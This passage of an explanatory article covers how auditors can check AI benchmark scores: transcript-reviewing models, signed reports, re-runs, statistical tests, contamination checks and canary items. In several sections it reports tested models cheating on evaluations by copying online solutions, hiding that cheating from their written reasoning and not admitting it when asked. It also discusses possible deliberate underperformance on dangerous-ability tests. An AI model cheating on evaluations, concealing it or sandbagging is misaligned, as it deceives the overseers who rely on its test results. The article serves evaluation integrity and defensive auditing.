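| Sol, Chrome hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

On the other two tests, Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, and two Anthropic models gained a little on the medical test. The temporary hallucination figures favoured Astra, showing its rate as about a fifth of Sol's instead of about a third.

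OpenAI said that it had made fixes and that most tests are noisy. Noise is a poor explanation for the hallucination rates, because both models' rates fell at the same time and later returned to exactly their old values, which new runs would be unlikely to produce. It seems more likely that someone replaced one set of results with another, perhaps from a different grader or set of items, and then put the first set back. The archived copies can't show who did this or why.

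Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They said a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. Forlini suggests it could explain the small rise in the coding score. Chen offers a more innocent explanation, which is that the test setup is usually still changing in the last days before a launch. The archived copies are equally consistent with both explanations.

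ARC Prize's own published results do explain one other change. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the public page gave 99.9%. In ARC Prize's results for the Provider Adapter, 98.6% is the score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort. OpenAI very probably switched to the high-effort score, in line with its stated rule of reporting the best score at any effort.

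OpenAI has given two explanations for Sol's higher score on the Chrome test. It told Forlini about the reasoning level that customers can't buy, and it cited the 300-turn limit in a footnote on its page. Both could be true, and the configurations in OpenAI's log would show whether they are. The log should also show how many attempts each model had. The test contains 20 vulnerabilities, so with one pass-or-fail attempt at each, scores would be multiples of 5% and 5.5% would be impossible. Ten attempts at each could give 5.5%, with 11 successes out of 200, and would also fit 11.5% and Astra's 39.0%.

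According to another footnote, OpenAI itself tested the Claude models on the medical test. It should therefore be able to name the run behind each version of those scores, unlike scores it copied from a leaderboard. Even on the current page, the Lithuanian edition gives the older Fable 5 a FrontierMath score of 90.2%, while the English edition gives 87.8%, a difference of one correct answer on 41 problems. Perhaps someone updated only one edition.

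### Reading the logs with a reviewer model

An auditor who gets the logs may face thousands of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did on each item. Keyword searches are quick but miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched hacking transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to find cases where a model had refused to continue. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that models also refused using different wording. Refusals matter to an auditor because they lower the score on a test of dangerous abilities, and staff who want a low score have a reason to leave them in.

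The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses AI models as reviewers, mainly to find tested models that cheat. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, gives a reason and lists the relevant messages. The program averages the ratings and reports cases that reach 5. It would not report a case rated 9, 3 and 2, which averages 4.7, even if the reviewer that gave the 9 was right.

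On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, the system found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task with an answer from the internet, and one in which o3 did. People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but CAISI warns that the system may have missed others.

For an audit of staff, the list should change to include a system prompt that differs from the plan, hints in the text of an item, changed time limits, and extra attempts. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, from the team behind a test of computer tasks, names one company that changed the test's time limits and hid encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another company uploaded each task's checking files along with its agent, which it said was an accident. In a third case, the agent copied solutions from the internet, and the team changed those scores to zero.

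Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts of every successful attempt and has a model review them. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, where people want high scores. But when a test measures a dangerous ability or a competitor's model, the auditor also needs transcripts of the failed attempts, because those would reveal a broken tool or a short time limit.

Reviewer models miss some alterations and flag some transcripts that nobody altered. Suppose 20 of 20,000 transcripts contain an alteration, and the reviewer catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 18 altered transcripts and about 200 unaltered ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that supplying the intended solution made false alarms much rarer. It recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and refining their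 instructions as people check the results. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats flags from its transcript scanner only as leads to investigate, and an auditor who might accuse a colleague should do the same.

Missed cases are harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) adds that the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. A reviewer therefore has to check the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The reviewer also can't find an alteration that leaves no mark in the transcript, such as a deleted run. To estimate how much the reviewer misses, the auditor can plant some altered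 transcripts and count how many the reviewer finds.

Publishing transcripts lets outsiders spot differences in how a test was run. CAISI discovered from other testers' transcripts that those testers had run a coding test without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. The test's documentation did not make clear which setting was preferred.

### Test reports that anyone can edit

A careful log does little good if staff copy its scores into a report that anyone can change. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) presents a free tool for testing AI agents and acknowledges that the tool still produces "unsigned JSON and HTML artifacts that any party in the chain could edit". Both are text formats, so anyone with access to the file can change a 58 to a 63 in a text editor within seconds.

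A digital signature reveals later edits to a report. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the report, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the report has not changed since. Testers shouldn't hold the secret key, because they could edit the report and sign it again. The report should also contain the hash of the log entry for each run, so a reader with access to the log can trace a published score back to its raw answers.

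Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add signatures and hashes of the test file, of the agent's version and of the models' names. Hashing a model's name is weaker than hashing its checkpoint, because it shows which model the tester requested but not which one produced the answers.

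## Re-running the tests and judging whether a gap is real

A digital signature reveals edits made to a test report after signing, but the score may already have been wrong by then. To check whether the model gets that score, an auditor has to re-run the test. The auditor chooses which results to repeat, obtains the configuration behind each one, runs each test as published and again in a standard configuration, and compares the scores. Comparing them is the hardest part, because two honest runs of the same test rarely give the same score.

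### Choosing which results to repeat

Re-running every test would often cost too much. Raza and colleagues propose that an independent evaluator repeat 2% of the results that organisations submit to a shared pool. The evaluator would cover every organisation at least once per cycle and use the remaining re-runs mainly for scores close to a safety cut-off. They have not yet tried this in practice.

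The choice of which results to re-run matters because 2% is a very small sample. If staff altered ten results in the pool and the evaluator picked 2% at random, the chance of re-running at least one altered result would be 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The chance rises to 40% if the evaluator repeats 5% of the results, 65% at 10% and 94% at 25%. These figures assume that a re-run always exposes an altered result, but often it won't.

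An auditor can improve the chance of picking an altered result, without doing more re-runs, by concentrating on the results staff have the most to gain from altering. Suppose ten of 500 results have been altered and the auditor can re-run ten. Fifty of the 500 are headline scores or lie close to a cut-off, and eight of the ten alterations are among those 50. If the auditor spends eight re-runs on the 50 and two on the other 450, the chance of picking at least one altered result is 78%. If only one of the ten alterations is among the 50, the chance drops to 19%, about the same as for a random sample, and if none is, it drops to 4%.

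The two re-runs outside the high-risk group are worth keeping, because without them staff would know which results nobody checks. For the same reason, the auditor should wait until the company has finalised its results before announcing which tests it will re-run.

Competitors' scores belong in the sample too. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download). Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight re-ran the comparison models in one common setup, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

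### Getting the configuration

Outsiders can rarely repeat a test from what a company publishes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 documented results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations. For 202 of them, the source omitted the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers, the limit on answer length, or both. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether one of those scores is wrong.

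An auditor inside the company can take the configuration from the run log. An outsider has to ask for it, and should request the system prompt, the effort setting, the number of attempts, and the limits on time, memory, turns and answer length, and ask whether the model could use the web. The auditor also needs the harness's exact version number, because popular coding harnesses release more than two updates a day, according to research cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). If the company can't supply the configuration, the auditor should record the result as impossible to repeat. The missing configuration is a fault in the company's records, but it doesn't prove that the score is false.

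### What the two repeats can show

The auditor repeats the test as published to check the company's claim. The auditor also runs it in the standard configuration, which is the same for every model, to see how much of the score depends on the company's own settings. Epoch AI runs its own tests with consistent, documented settings across models.

If both repeats match the published score, the result is reproducible and the configuration makes little difference. The score could still mislead, because a model trained on the test items will do well every time, and the company may have given the auditor a different model from the one it sells.

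If a repeat with the company's published configuration matches the reported score but a repeat with the standard configuration comes out lower, the company's configuration is raising the score. ARC Prize found this when it tested Astra with two harnesses. If the company described its configuration, nobody has altered the result, but customers who use the model differently should expect lower performance.

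If a re-run that follows the published method falls short of the published score by more than chance would explain, either the description leaves out something that affected the score or the re-run went wrong. Only this outcome suggests an alteration, and the auditor still has to rule out several innocent causes.

An auditor who runs only the standard configuration can't tell these cases apart. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares developers' scores on SWE-bench Verified with the best results from freely available harnesses:

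| Model | Developer's score | Best open harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 77.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 74.2% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 variants | 80.0% | 72.8% | 7.2 |

The survey attributes the Claude and Gemini gaps to choices in the developers' harnesses, such as better prompts and selecting among several candidate answers. It adds that differences in model version complicate the GPT-5 comparison. The explanation is plausible, but these figures can't establish it, because a company could produce a gap of the same size by quietly dropping some failed items. Someone would have to repeat the test in the developer's own harness to tell the two explanations apart.

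*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online proposal for outside testing, suggests that an auditor run both the company's setup and a standard one and report both scores. The extra run costs money, but it is worth the expense for any score a company puts in a headline.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight scores

Epoch AI has compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested. It divided each model's gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score. GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points, for example, is 0.55 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time, which is the p-value in the last column.

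| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
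| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

No gap was statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05), and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test, but a single comparison like this misses small ones. A real gap must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is about 6 points with a standard error of 2.2. If a company had inflated GPT-5's score by 3 points, the inflation would have gone undetected roughly three times in four.

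The average of the eight gaps is more informative about developers in general. It is 0.66 points, with a standard error of about 0.96 points (the square root of the sum of the gaps' squared standard errors, divided by eight). The data are therefore compatible with anything from no inflation to an average inflation of about 2.5 points.

For the Mistral row, Epoch AI used a third party's GPQA score, which Mistral had endorsed, because the company had not published its own for that model. The row therefore does not test a developer's honesty. Without it, the average gap is 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.0, which is still compatible with zero.

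Llama 4 Maverick passed, even though it is the best-known case of a misleading score. The documented problem was with its Arena rating, which a test of science questions can't detect. Maverick's gap of 2.8 points is the largest in the table but only one standard error, so it neither supports nor refutes LeCun's claim that Meta used different models for different benchmarks.

Epoch AI warns that its comparison covers only one test and one model per developer. Staff who altered GPQA Diamond scores would also be more likely to get caught, because the test is short and public and many outsiders run it. They would run less risk with an expensive or private test that nobody else can repeat.

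### Comparing the answers item by item

Epoch AI had to compare total scores, which discards the results for individual questions. Testers usually average 8 to 32 runs of GPQA Diamond. With eight runs of a model that scores about 85%, random variation in its answers would give a standard error of less than 1 point. The rest of the 2 to 3 point standard error in the table comes from the choice of questions, because another 198 questions might have been easier or harder. But the company and the auditor used the same questions, so that uncertainty should not count when the auditor judges the gap between their scores.

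Suppose a company reports that its model answered 172 of the 198 items correctly, and the auditor's re-run gets 161. The gap is 11 items, or 5.6 points. If the auditor treats the two totals as independent samples, the gap has a standard error of 3.7 points and a p-value of about 0.13, which most people would put down to chance. Now suppose the company also hands over its mark for each item:

| | Right in the re-run | Wrong in the re-run |
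|---|---|---|
| Right in the report | 158 | 14 |
| Wrong in the report | 3 | 23 |

On 181 items the two runs agree, so those items contribute nothing to the gap. The other 17 changed, and if only chance separated the runs, each would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other. The question is then how often 17 tosses of a fair coin give a split of 14 to 3 or worse:

p = 2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680) / 2¹⁷ = 1,668 / 131,072 ≈ 0.013

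The numbers in brackets are the ways to get zero, one, two and three heads, and the factor of 2 covers splits in either direction. This is McNemar's exact test. The result justifies investigating the gap, even though it looked like chance in the totals.

Liu and Han ran seven models through three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, 13% of the outcomes typically differed between two identical runs. On a larger set of easier tasks, the figure was 6% to 8% for the one model they repeated in every harness. A change in 17 of 198 items, or 9%, is therefore ordinary. The direction of the changes in this example is suspicious, because changes mostly cancel out when nobody has tampered with the results.

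The auditor can estimate in advance how small a gap the re-run will find. If d is the share of items that change between identical runs, n the number of items and k the number of runs on each side, the smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection is roughly

2.8 × √(d / (n × k)).

With d at 13%, this gives:

| Items | One run on each side | Five runs on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 7.2 points | 3.2 points |
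| 445 | 4.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |

Liu and Han also get about 5 points for 445 tasks. The formula is too optimistic for very short tests. On their 45 hard tasks, only about six outcomes changed between runs, so the result would have been barely significant even if all six had changed in the same direction.

A gap that is significant in one run can also lose its significance when another run is included. In Liu and Han's first run of one DeepSeek model on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, a significant difference. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. An auditor who had seen only the second run would have reported a gap that was at least partly due to chance.

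The risk grows with the number of results audited. If an auditor compares 20 honest results and flags every p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 for 20. The p-value of 0.013 in the example would then not be significant on its own. Before accusing anybody, the auditor should repeat that test several more times, with the number of repeats fixed in advance.

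Raza and colleagues would flag a re-run whose score falls outside the published score's confidence interval. This test is easy to apply, but it again uses only total scores. A company can give an auditor the item numbers and marks without revealing the questions, so secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding that data.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

#### The harness

A faulty connection between a model and a test can greatly lower the score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) connected the same model, GLM 5.1, to a coding test in two ways through the agent program OpenClaw. With the simpler connection, the model had to write a patch, a text that specifies which lines of code to change, and it solved 19.3% of the tasks. Many of these patches failed because of small errors such as a wrong line number. With the fuller connection, the model edited the files directly and the harness produced the patch, and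 the model solved 71.2%. An auditor who used the simpler connection to check an honest score of 71.2% would wrongly find it 52 points too high.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters once it works properly. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. One of their examples is Grok 4, which scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a public harness and 72% to 75% in the one built by its developer, xAI. Liu and Han found much smaller effects. None of their three harnesses consistently scored highest, and on the larger task set they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

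Liu and Han have the better evidence for mature harnesses because they repeated their runs, which most earlier comparisons did not. They still found exceptions, including one model that lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, apparently because that harness does not let a model continue a reply that has reached the length limit. Thirty-four attempts ended at that limit, and all but one failed. An auditor who sees a gap of that size between two good harnesses should check the logs for a similarly specific cause.

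#### Reasoning effort and access to the model

Astra's score in ARC Prize's standard harness depended heavily on effort, so a wrong effort setting can easily explain a large gap. The setting can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI tested an open model, gpt-oss, through a service that passes requests to other companies' computers. One of those companies, Amazon, did not receive the effort setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Counting the tokens in the answers would reveal this problem, because higher effort normally produces longer reasoning.

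Other hosting companies returned empty or cut-off answers, or refused requests because too many had arrived at once. If an error persisted after several attempts, Epoch AI counted it as a wrong answer in this experiment, which lowered those companies' scores. Epoch AI also cites the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on one test between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

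#### The computers running the test

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a gap between the company's own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and those on the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded its memory allowance even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system was more lenient. Anthropic's engineers then ran the same Claude model under six sets of limits, and it scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

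Providing up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and did not change the score significantly. Beyond that, the test became easier because the model could use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points until testers have matched the setups. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for each task in version 4.0.

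Most faults of this kind lower the re-run's score, so a careless re-run can make an honest company look as if it had inflated its result.

#### The grader

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, isolated the effect of marking by saving systems' answers and marking them again under different rules. Most of their systems read documents and list relations between the people, places and organisations mentioned. In 57 checks on pairs of these systems, changing a rule reversed the ranking 13 times. Ten of the reversals came from switching between one confidence cut-off for all systems and a separate cut-off for each. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the 13 reversals are therefore much weaker evidence than 13 independent cases would be.

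They found the same kind of effect on programming tests. Re-marking the same saved programs with stricter checks lowered one pass rate from 79.4% to 65.6%, though the ranking of the three models stayed the same. The required output format had a larger effect and could change a pass rate by up to 84 percentage points.

An auditor can test this explanation by marking the company's saved answers and the re-run's answers with the same grader. If the gap disappears, the grader caused it. This check is quick. Lu and colleagues ran 14 such comparisons in 47 seconds on an ordinary processor. To judge a claim about rankings, the auditor compares one model's lead with how far a change of marking rule moves the scores. If the model leads by 5 points and a new rule moves each score by at most 2, the new rule can't reverse the ranking.

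Lu and colleagues ran the published checkpoints of some document-reading systems through the developers' own software and got scores 3.6 to 10 points below the published ones. When they trained new versions of the systems, the scores were much closer to those published. This suggests a fault in the released files or software, but an auditor who had stopped after the first attempt might have accused the developers of inflating their results.

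#### Chance and cheating by the model

Agents' test scores vary a lot between runs even when nothing changes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. A single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the randomness setting at zero. An auditor should therefore run the chosen configuration at least twice and compare the gap with the difference between those runs.

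A model may also cheat in the company's run but not in the auditor's, for example because only the first run had web access. The size of the gap helps the auditor judge whether cheating explains it. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs for one hacking test, and in 0.1% to 0.2% for each type of cheating they identified on SWE-bench Verified. Rates this low could not explain a gap of several points, but the 4.8% they found on another hacking test could. All these figures are also minimums, so the auditor should still read the transcripts of the items whose results changed.

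When several explanations remain, the auditor can change one part of the re-run at a time to match the company's setup, starting with the easiest. If the gap closes when the auditor switches to the company's memory limit, the difference in limits probably caused it. The auditor should then switch back and check that the gap returns. If the gap remains after every change, and the auditor has the right checkpoint and items, an alteration becomes much more likely.

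### Scores that staff lowered on purpose

Repeating a test of dangerous abilities as published is a weak check, because staff may have chosen a configuration that hides the ability, in which case the re-run will reproduce the low score. The auditor instead needs people outside the original team to try hard to get a higher score. They can use a better harness, more reasoning effort, longer time limits and several attempts, and they should have a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse. Grok 4's scores differed by 13 to 16 points between its two harnesses, which gives an idea of how much an ordinary but unsuitable setup can hide.

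A much higher score from the outside team shows that the model has the ability, but not that anyone hid it, since the first team may have been less skilled. Logs showing that the first team tried the better setup, got a high score and left it out would be far stronger evidence of hiding.

Earlier checkpoints offer another comparison. Suppose a company saves four checkpoints during training and runs a 200-task hacking test and a coding test on each:

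| Checkpoint | Hacking test | Coding test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 70% |
| 2 | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 44% | 77% |
| 4 (release candidate) | 29% | 79% |

The hacking score fell 15 points, about three standard errors, while the coding score kept improving. Staff may have weakened the final test or trained the model to do badly on it. But safety training might also have taught the model to refuse hacking tasks, so the auditor should count refusals in the transcripts. A model can also underperform without staff having trained it to. Running checkpoint 3 in the configuration that staff used for checkpoint 4 would help separate these causes. A score of about 29% would mean the fall came from a change in configuration, while a score still near 44% would mean the model itself had changed.

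Other tests give a rough idea of what score to expect. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fitted a line to the scores of 34 models:

GPQA Diamond = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified + 46.4

A model that scores 80% on the coding test should therefore score about 87% on the science test. However, the 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points either way, so any score above about 71% is consistent with the line. Staff could lower such a model's science score by more than 10 points without making it stand out.

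Combining many tests should give a better prediction. Epoch AI fits a single capability scale to 59 benchmarks and reports a position on it for 264 models. An auditor could estimate a model's position from its other scores and check whether the suspicious score is far lower than that position predicts. This works best when the tests are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example in which a score of 50% on a difficult mathematics test locates a model to within 0.75 points on Epoch AI's scale, while a score of 95% locates it only to within 4 points. The article warns against trusting its simplified curves too much.

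*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high a score models can reach with a given amount of training compute. If auditors know a model's training compute, they can also compare its score with that limit. A model that scores far below it may just be a poor model, so this comparison is better for choosing which low scores to investigate than for proving that staff caused them.

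### Items the model has never seen

Re-running a test on the same items can't reveal that the model was trained on them. An auditor who suspects this needs new items, or existing ones that the developer has never had.

Well-known public tests are especially weak here. When Liu and Han first ran SWE-bench Verified with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked web access. Blocking access stops a model from looking up an answer during the test, but not from reproducing one from its training data. Liu and Han do not claim that any developer trained on the test items.

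New items may simply be harder than the old ones, so the auditor also needs reference models that can't have seen either set, such as models that finished training before the old test came out. Suppose the model under audit solves 84% of 200 old items and 70% of 200 new ones, while three reference models lose 3 points on average. This suggests that the new items are slightly harder, which leaves 11 points of the drop unexplained. Because the two sets contain different items, the auditor can't compare answers item by item, and the audited model's drop has a standard error of about 4 points. Detecting a leak that added only 3 or 4 points would take far more than 200 items.

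*Prescriptive Scaling* describes a check that needs no new test items. The check compares benchmarks to see whether scores on one rose unusually after its release, as they would if developers had begun training on it. An unusual rise can point an auditor to a suspicious test, but models may also have improved at that kind of task for legitimate reasons.

The auditor should write the new items in the same style as the old ones and try them on the reference models first. The auditor should then use them only once on the developer's servers, because the developer could save them. A large unexplained drop in score on the new items is good evidence that the old items, or close copies, reached the training data. The auditor then has to search the training files to find out how they got there.

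## Checking that the auditor gets the real model and its real answers

New test items are useless if the developer connects the auditor to a different model from the one it sells, or edits the answers before the auditor sees them. A re-run can then even seem to confirm a false score. The auditor usually sees only the text the developer's servers return, so it needs extra checks to rule this out.

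Volkswagen fooled emissions inspectors in a similar way. It sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars contained the software.

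Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its public Ad Library for scam advertisements, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use this case to show what can happen when a company sees an auditor's queries. Meta looked compliant and avoided a crackdown without paying to check advertisements systematically.

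### Two changed answers out of 400

Godinot and colleagues study fairness audits. Suppose a bank's model approves or refuses loans, and the auditor sends it 400 applications, half from men and half from women. The bank passes if the two approval rates differ by no more than 0.05. The true gap is 0.06, with women approved less often, so the bank should fail. But changing one woman's refusal to an approval raises the women's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the bank can pass by changing two refusals.

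The smallest number of changes that will do is

m = (d − ε) × n_min, rounded up,

where d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap the auditor allows and n_min is the number of items in the smaller group. An unbalanced audit is even easier to manipulate. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, one changed answer would be enough.

To catch such changes, the auditor can include canary items, which are items whose true answers from the model the auditor already knows. The auditor could collect these answers beforehand through an ordinary customer account. The chance of catching at least one change is

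1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

Here n is the number of items in the audit, m is the number of answers the developer changes and k is the number of canary items. The letter q stands for the probability that a canary item looks like any other item to the developer. If q is 1, the developer can't recognise any of them, and an audit of 400 items gives these chances:

| Answers changed | 5 canary items | 20 canary items | 50 canary items |
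|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 10 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 40 | 41% | 88% | 99% |

Canary items are therefore good at catching large-scale editing but would often miss the two changes that the bank needs. They are also much less effective if they are recognisable. If q falls to 0.5, the chance of catching 40 changes with 20 canary items drops from 88% to 64%.

### Hiding the audit items in a larger set

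A developer that doesn't know which answers the auditor will read can't rely on changing just two. In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the developer and auditor first agree on a large set of candidate items, say 2,000. The developer runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a short cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing any answer later. The auditor then picks 400 items at random and reads only those answers, using private information retrieval, a technique for looking up database entries without revealing to the database's owner which ones. A lookup took about 0.1 seconds in a 1-gibibyte database and 3.6 seconds in an 8-gibibyte one.

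The developer now has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 items. It also needs a safety margin, because a random 400 may show a larger gap than the full set does. Godinot and colleagues calculate that the developer can be sure enough of passing if it makes

m = (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

changes, where δ is the risk of failure it will accept and N_min is the size of the smaller group in the full set. For the bank, with δ at 5%, the square root comes to 0.21. That is more than the permitted gap of 0.05, so the bank can't be that safe. The most it can do is remove the whole gap, which takes 0.06 × 1,000, or 60 changes. This is 3% of the answers instead of 0.5%, and 20 canary items would catch it 46% of the time instead of 10%.

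The formula gives a number of changes that is enough for the developer, but it doesn't prove that a less cautious developer needs that many. If the bank changed only 10 of the 2,000 answers, the gap in the full set would be exactly 0.05 and the bank would pass about half the time. It would still have changed 0.5% of the answers, so the canary items would work no better than before. The improvement comes from the extra changes a developer makes to be safe, which a developer willing to risk failing may not make.

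The example also shows that 400 items are too few for such a strict limit. If about half of all applicants get loans, even a perfectly fair model would fail about a quarter of the time by chance.

Godinot and colleagues applied their calculations to models they had trained on three real datasets. The simulated developer tried to hide half of its gap. Four of their seven comparisons show the range of results:

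| Prediction and groups compared | Changes if the developer knows the items | Changes if the items are hidden | Caught with 50 canary items, known | Caught with 50 canary items, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

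The percentages were calculated from the detection formula with q at 0.8, not observed in developers who tried to cheat. In all seven comparisons, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so the researchers counted the changes needed to remove the whole gap. Removing the whole gap instead of half doubles the share of changed answers, which explains most of the improvement. The hate speech case stays almost undetectable because its gap is tiny and one language group makes up only 8% of the items.

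### From fairness to capability and personality tests

The method also works for other measures if the auditor can work out how much one changed answer moves the result. On a 400-item capability test, one answer moves the score by 0.25 percentage points, so staff who want to raise a score from 60% to 65% have to turn 20 failures into successes. Using 20 randomly chosen canary items would catch them 64% of the time.

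The auditor is more likely to catch edits by choosing canary items whose answers staff would want to change. To raise the score, staff would edit only answers to the 160 items that the model failed. If the model fails all 20 canary items, the chance of catching the edits rises to 93%. Canary items that the model solves would never reveal these edits. On a test of dangerous abilities, staff would turn successes into failures, so the auditor needs canary items that the model solves.

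A language model's answers vary between runs, so the auditor should try each possible canary item about 20 times on the customers' product and keep only those with a consistent result. A model that fails an item all 20 times could still have a success rate of up to about 14%. One unexpected success in the audit is therefore a reason to look further, but several would be hard to explain by chance.

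Hiding the audit items among others is cheap for short questions but expensive for long tasks. Running 2,000 tasks when the auditor will read only 400 answers costs five times as much as running those 400 alone, and it shows the developer 1,600 more secret items. A Big Five questionnaire is cheap to run but has only 44 statements among which to hide the audit items, so an auditor testing personality would do better with several hundred prompts that test behaviour.

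Hidden items only hinder a developer that edits answers one at a time. Adding a sentence to the system prompt or swapping the checkpoint affects 2,000 answers as easily as 400. Canary items can still reveal a swap if the substitute model answers them differently, but to detect swaps reliably, the auditor has to compare many more answers with those the real model would give.

### What the auditor knows and the developer doesn't

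Auditors can compare a model's answers with what they already know about how it should behave. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor starts with a prior, which is the set of models it could reasonably expect to find. To build this set, the auditor privately collects examples with known correct answers and includes any model whose error on them is below a threshold. The developer passes only if its answers meet the audit's requirement and look like those of a model in the set.

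This only works if the developer doesn't know the prior, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove. Some models in the expected set must meet the requirement, because otherwise the auditor could fail every developer without running an audit. A developer that knows the expected set can copy the answers of one of those models and appear both compliant and honest.

If the developer doesn't know the prior, its best strategy is to change as few answers as possible and hope the result still looks normal. The auditor is more likely to notice the changes when the private examples are far from anything that would meet the requirement, because the developer then has to move its answers further from what the auditor expects. The theory assumes an honest developer's model always falls within the expected set. In practice, an auditor who sets the threshold too strictly will accuse honest developers.

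Public scores are therefore a poor basis for predicting how an audited model should score. A developer that wants to hide a dangerous ability can look up the score that other benchmarks predict for its model and edit the model's answers so that it scores slightly lower. Conversations that customers have given the auditor in confidence are more useful. Suppose the auditor has 100 conversations in which the product abandoned a correct answer under pressure. If the audited model keeps the correct answer in 95 of the same situations, the developer has to show that it updated the product in the meantime.

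### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

The auditor can also check the audited model against the product that customers use. They open an ordinary customer account, send the same prompts through it and through the developer's audit interface, and test whether the answers could come from the same model. Researchers developed most of these tests to catch resellers that charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one.

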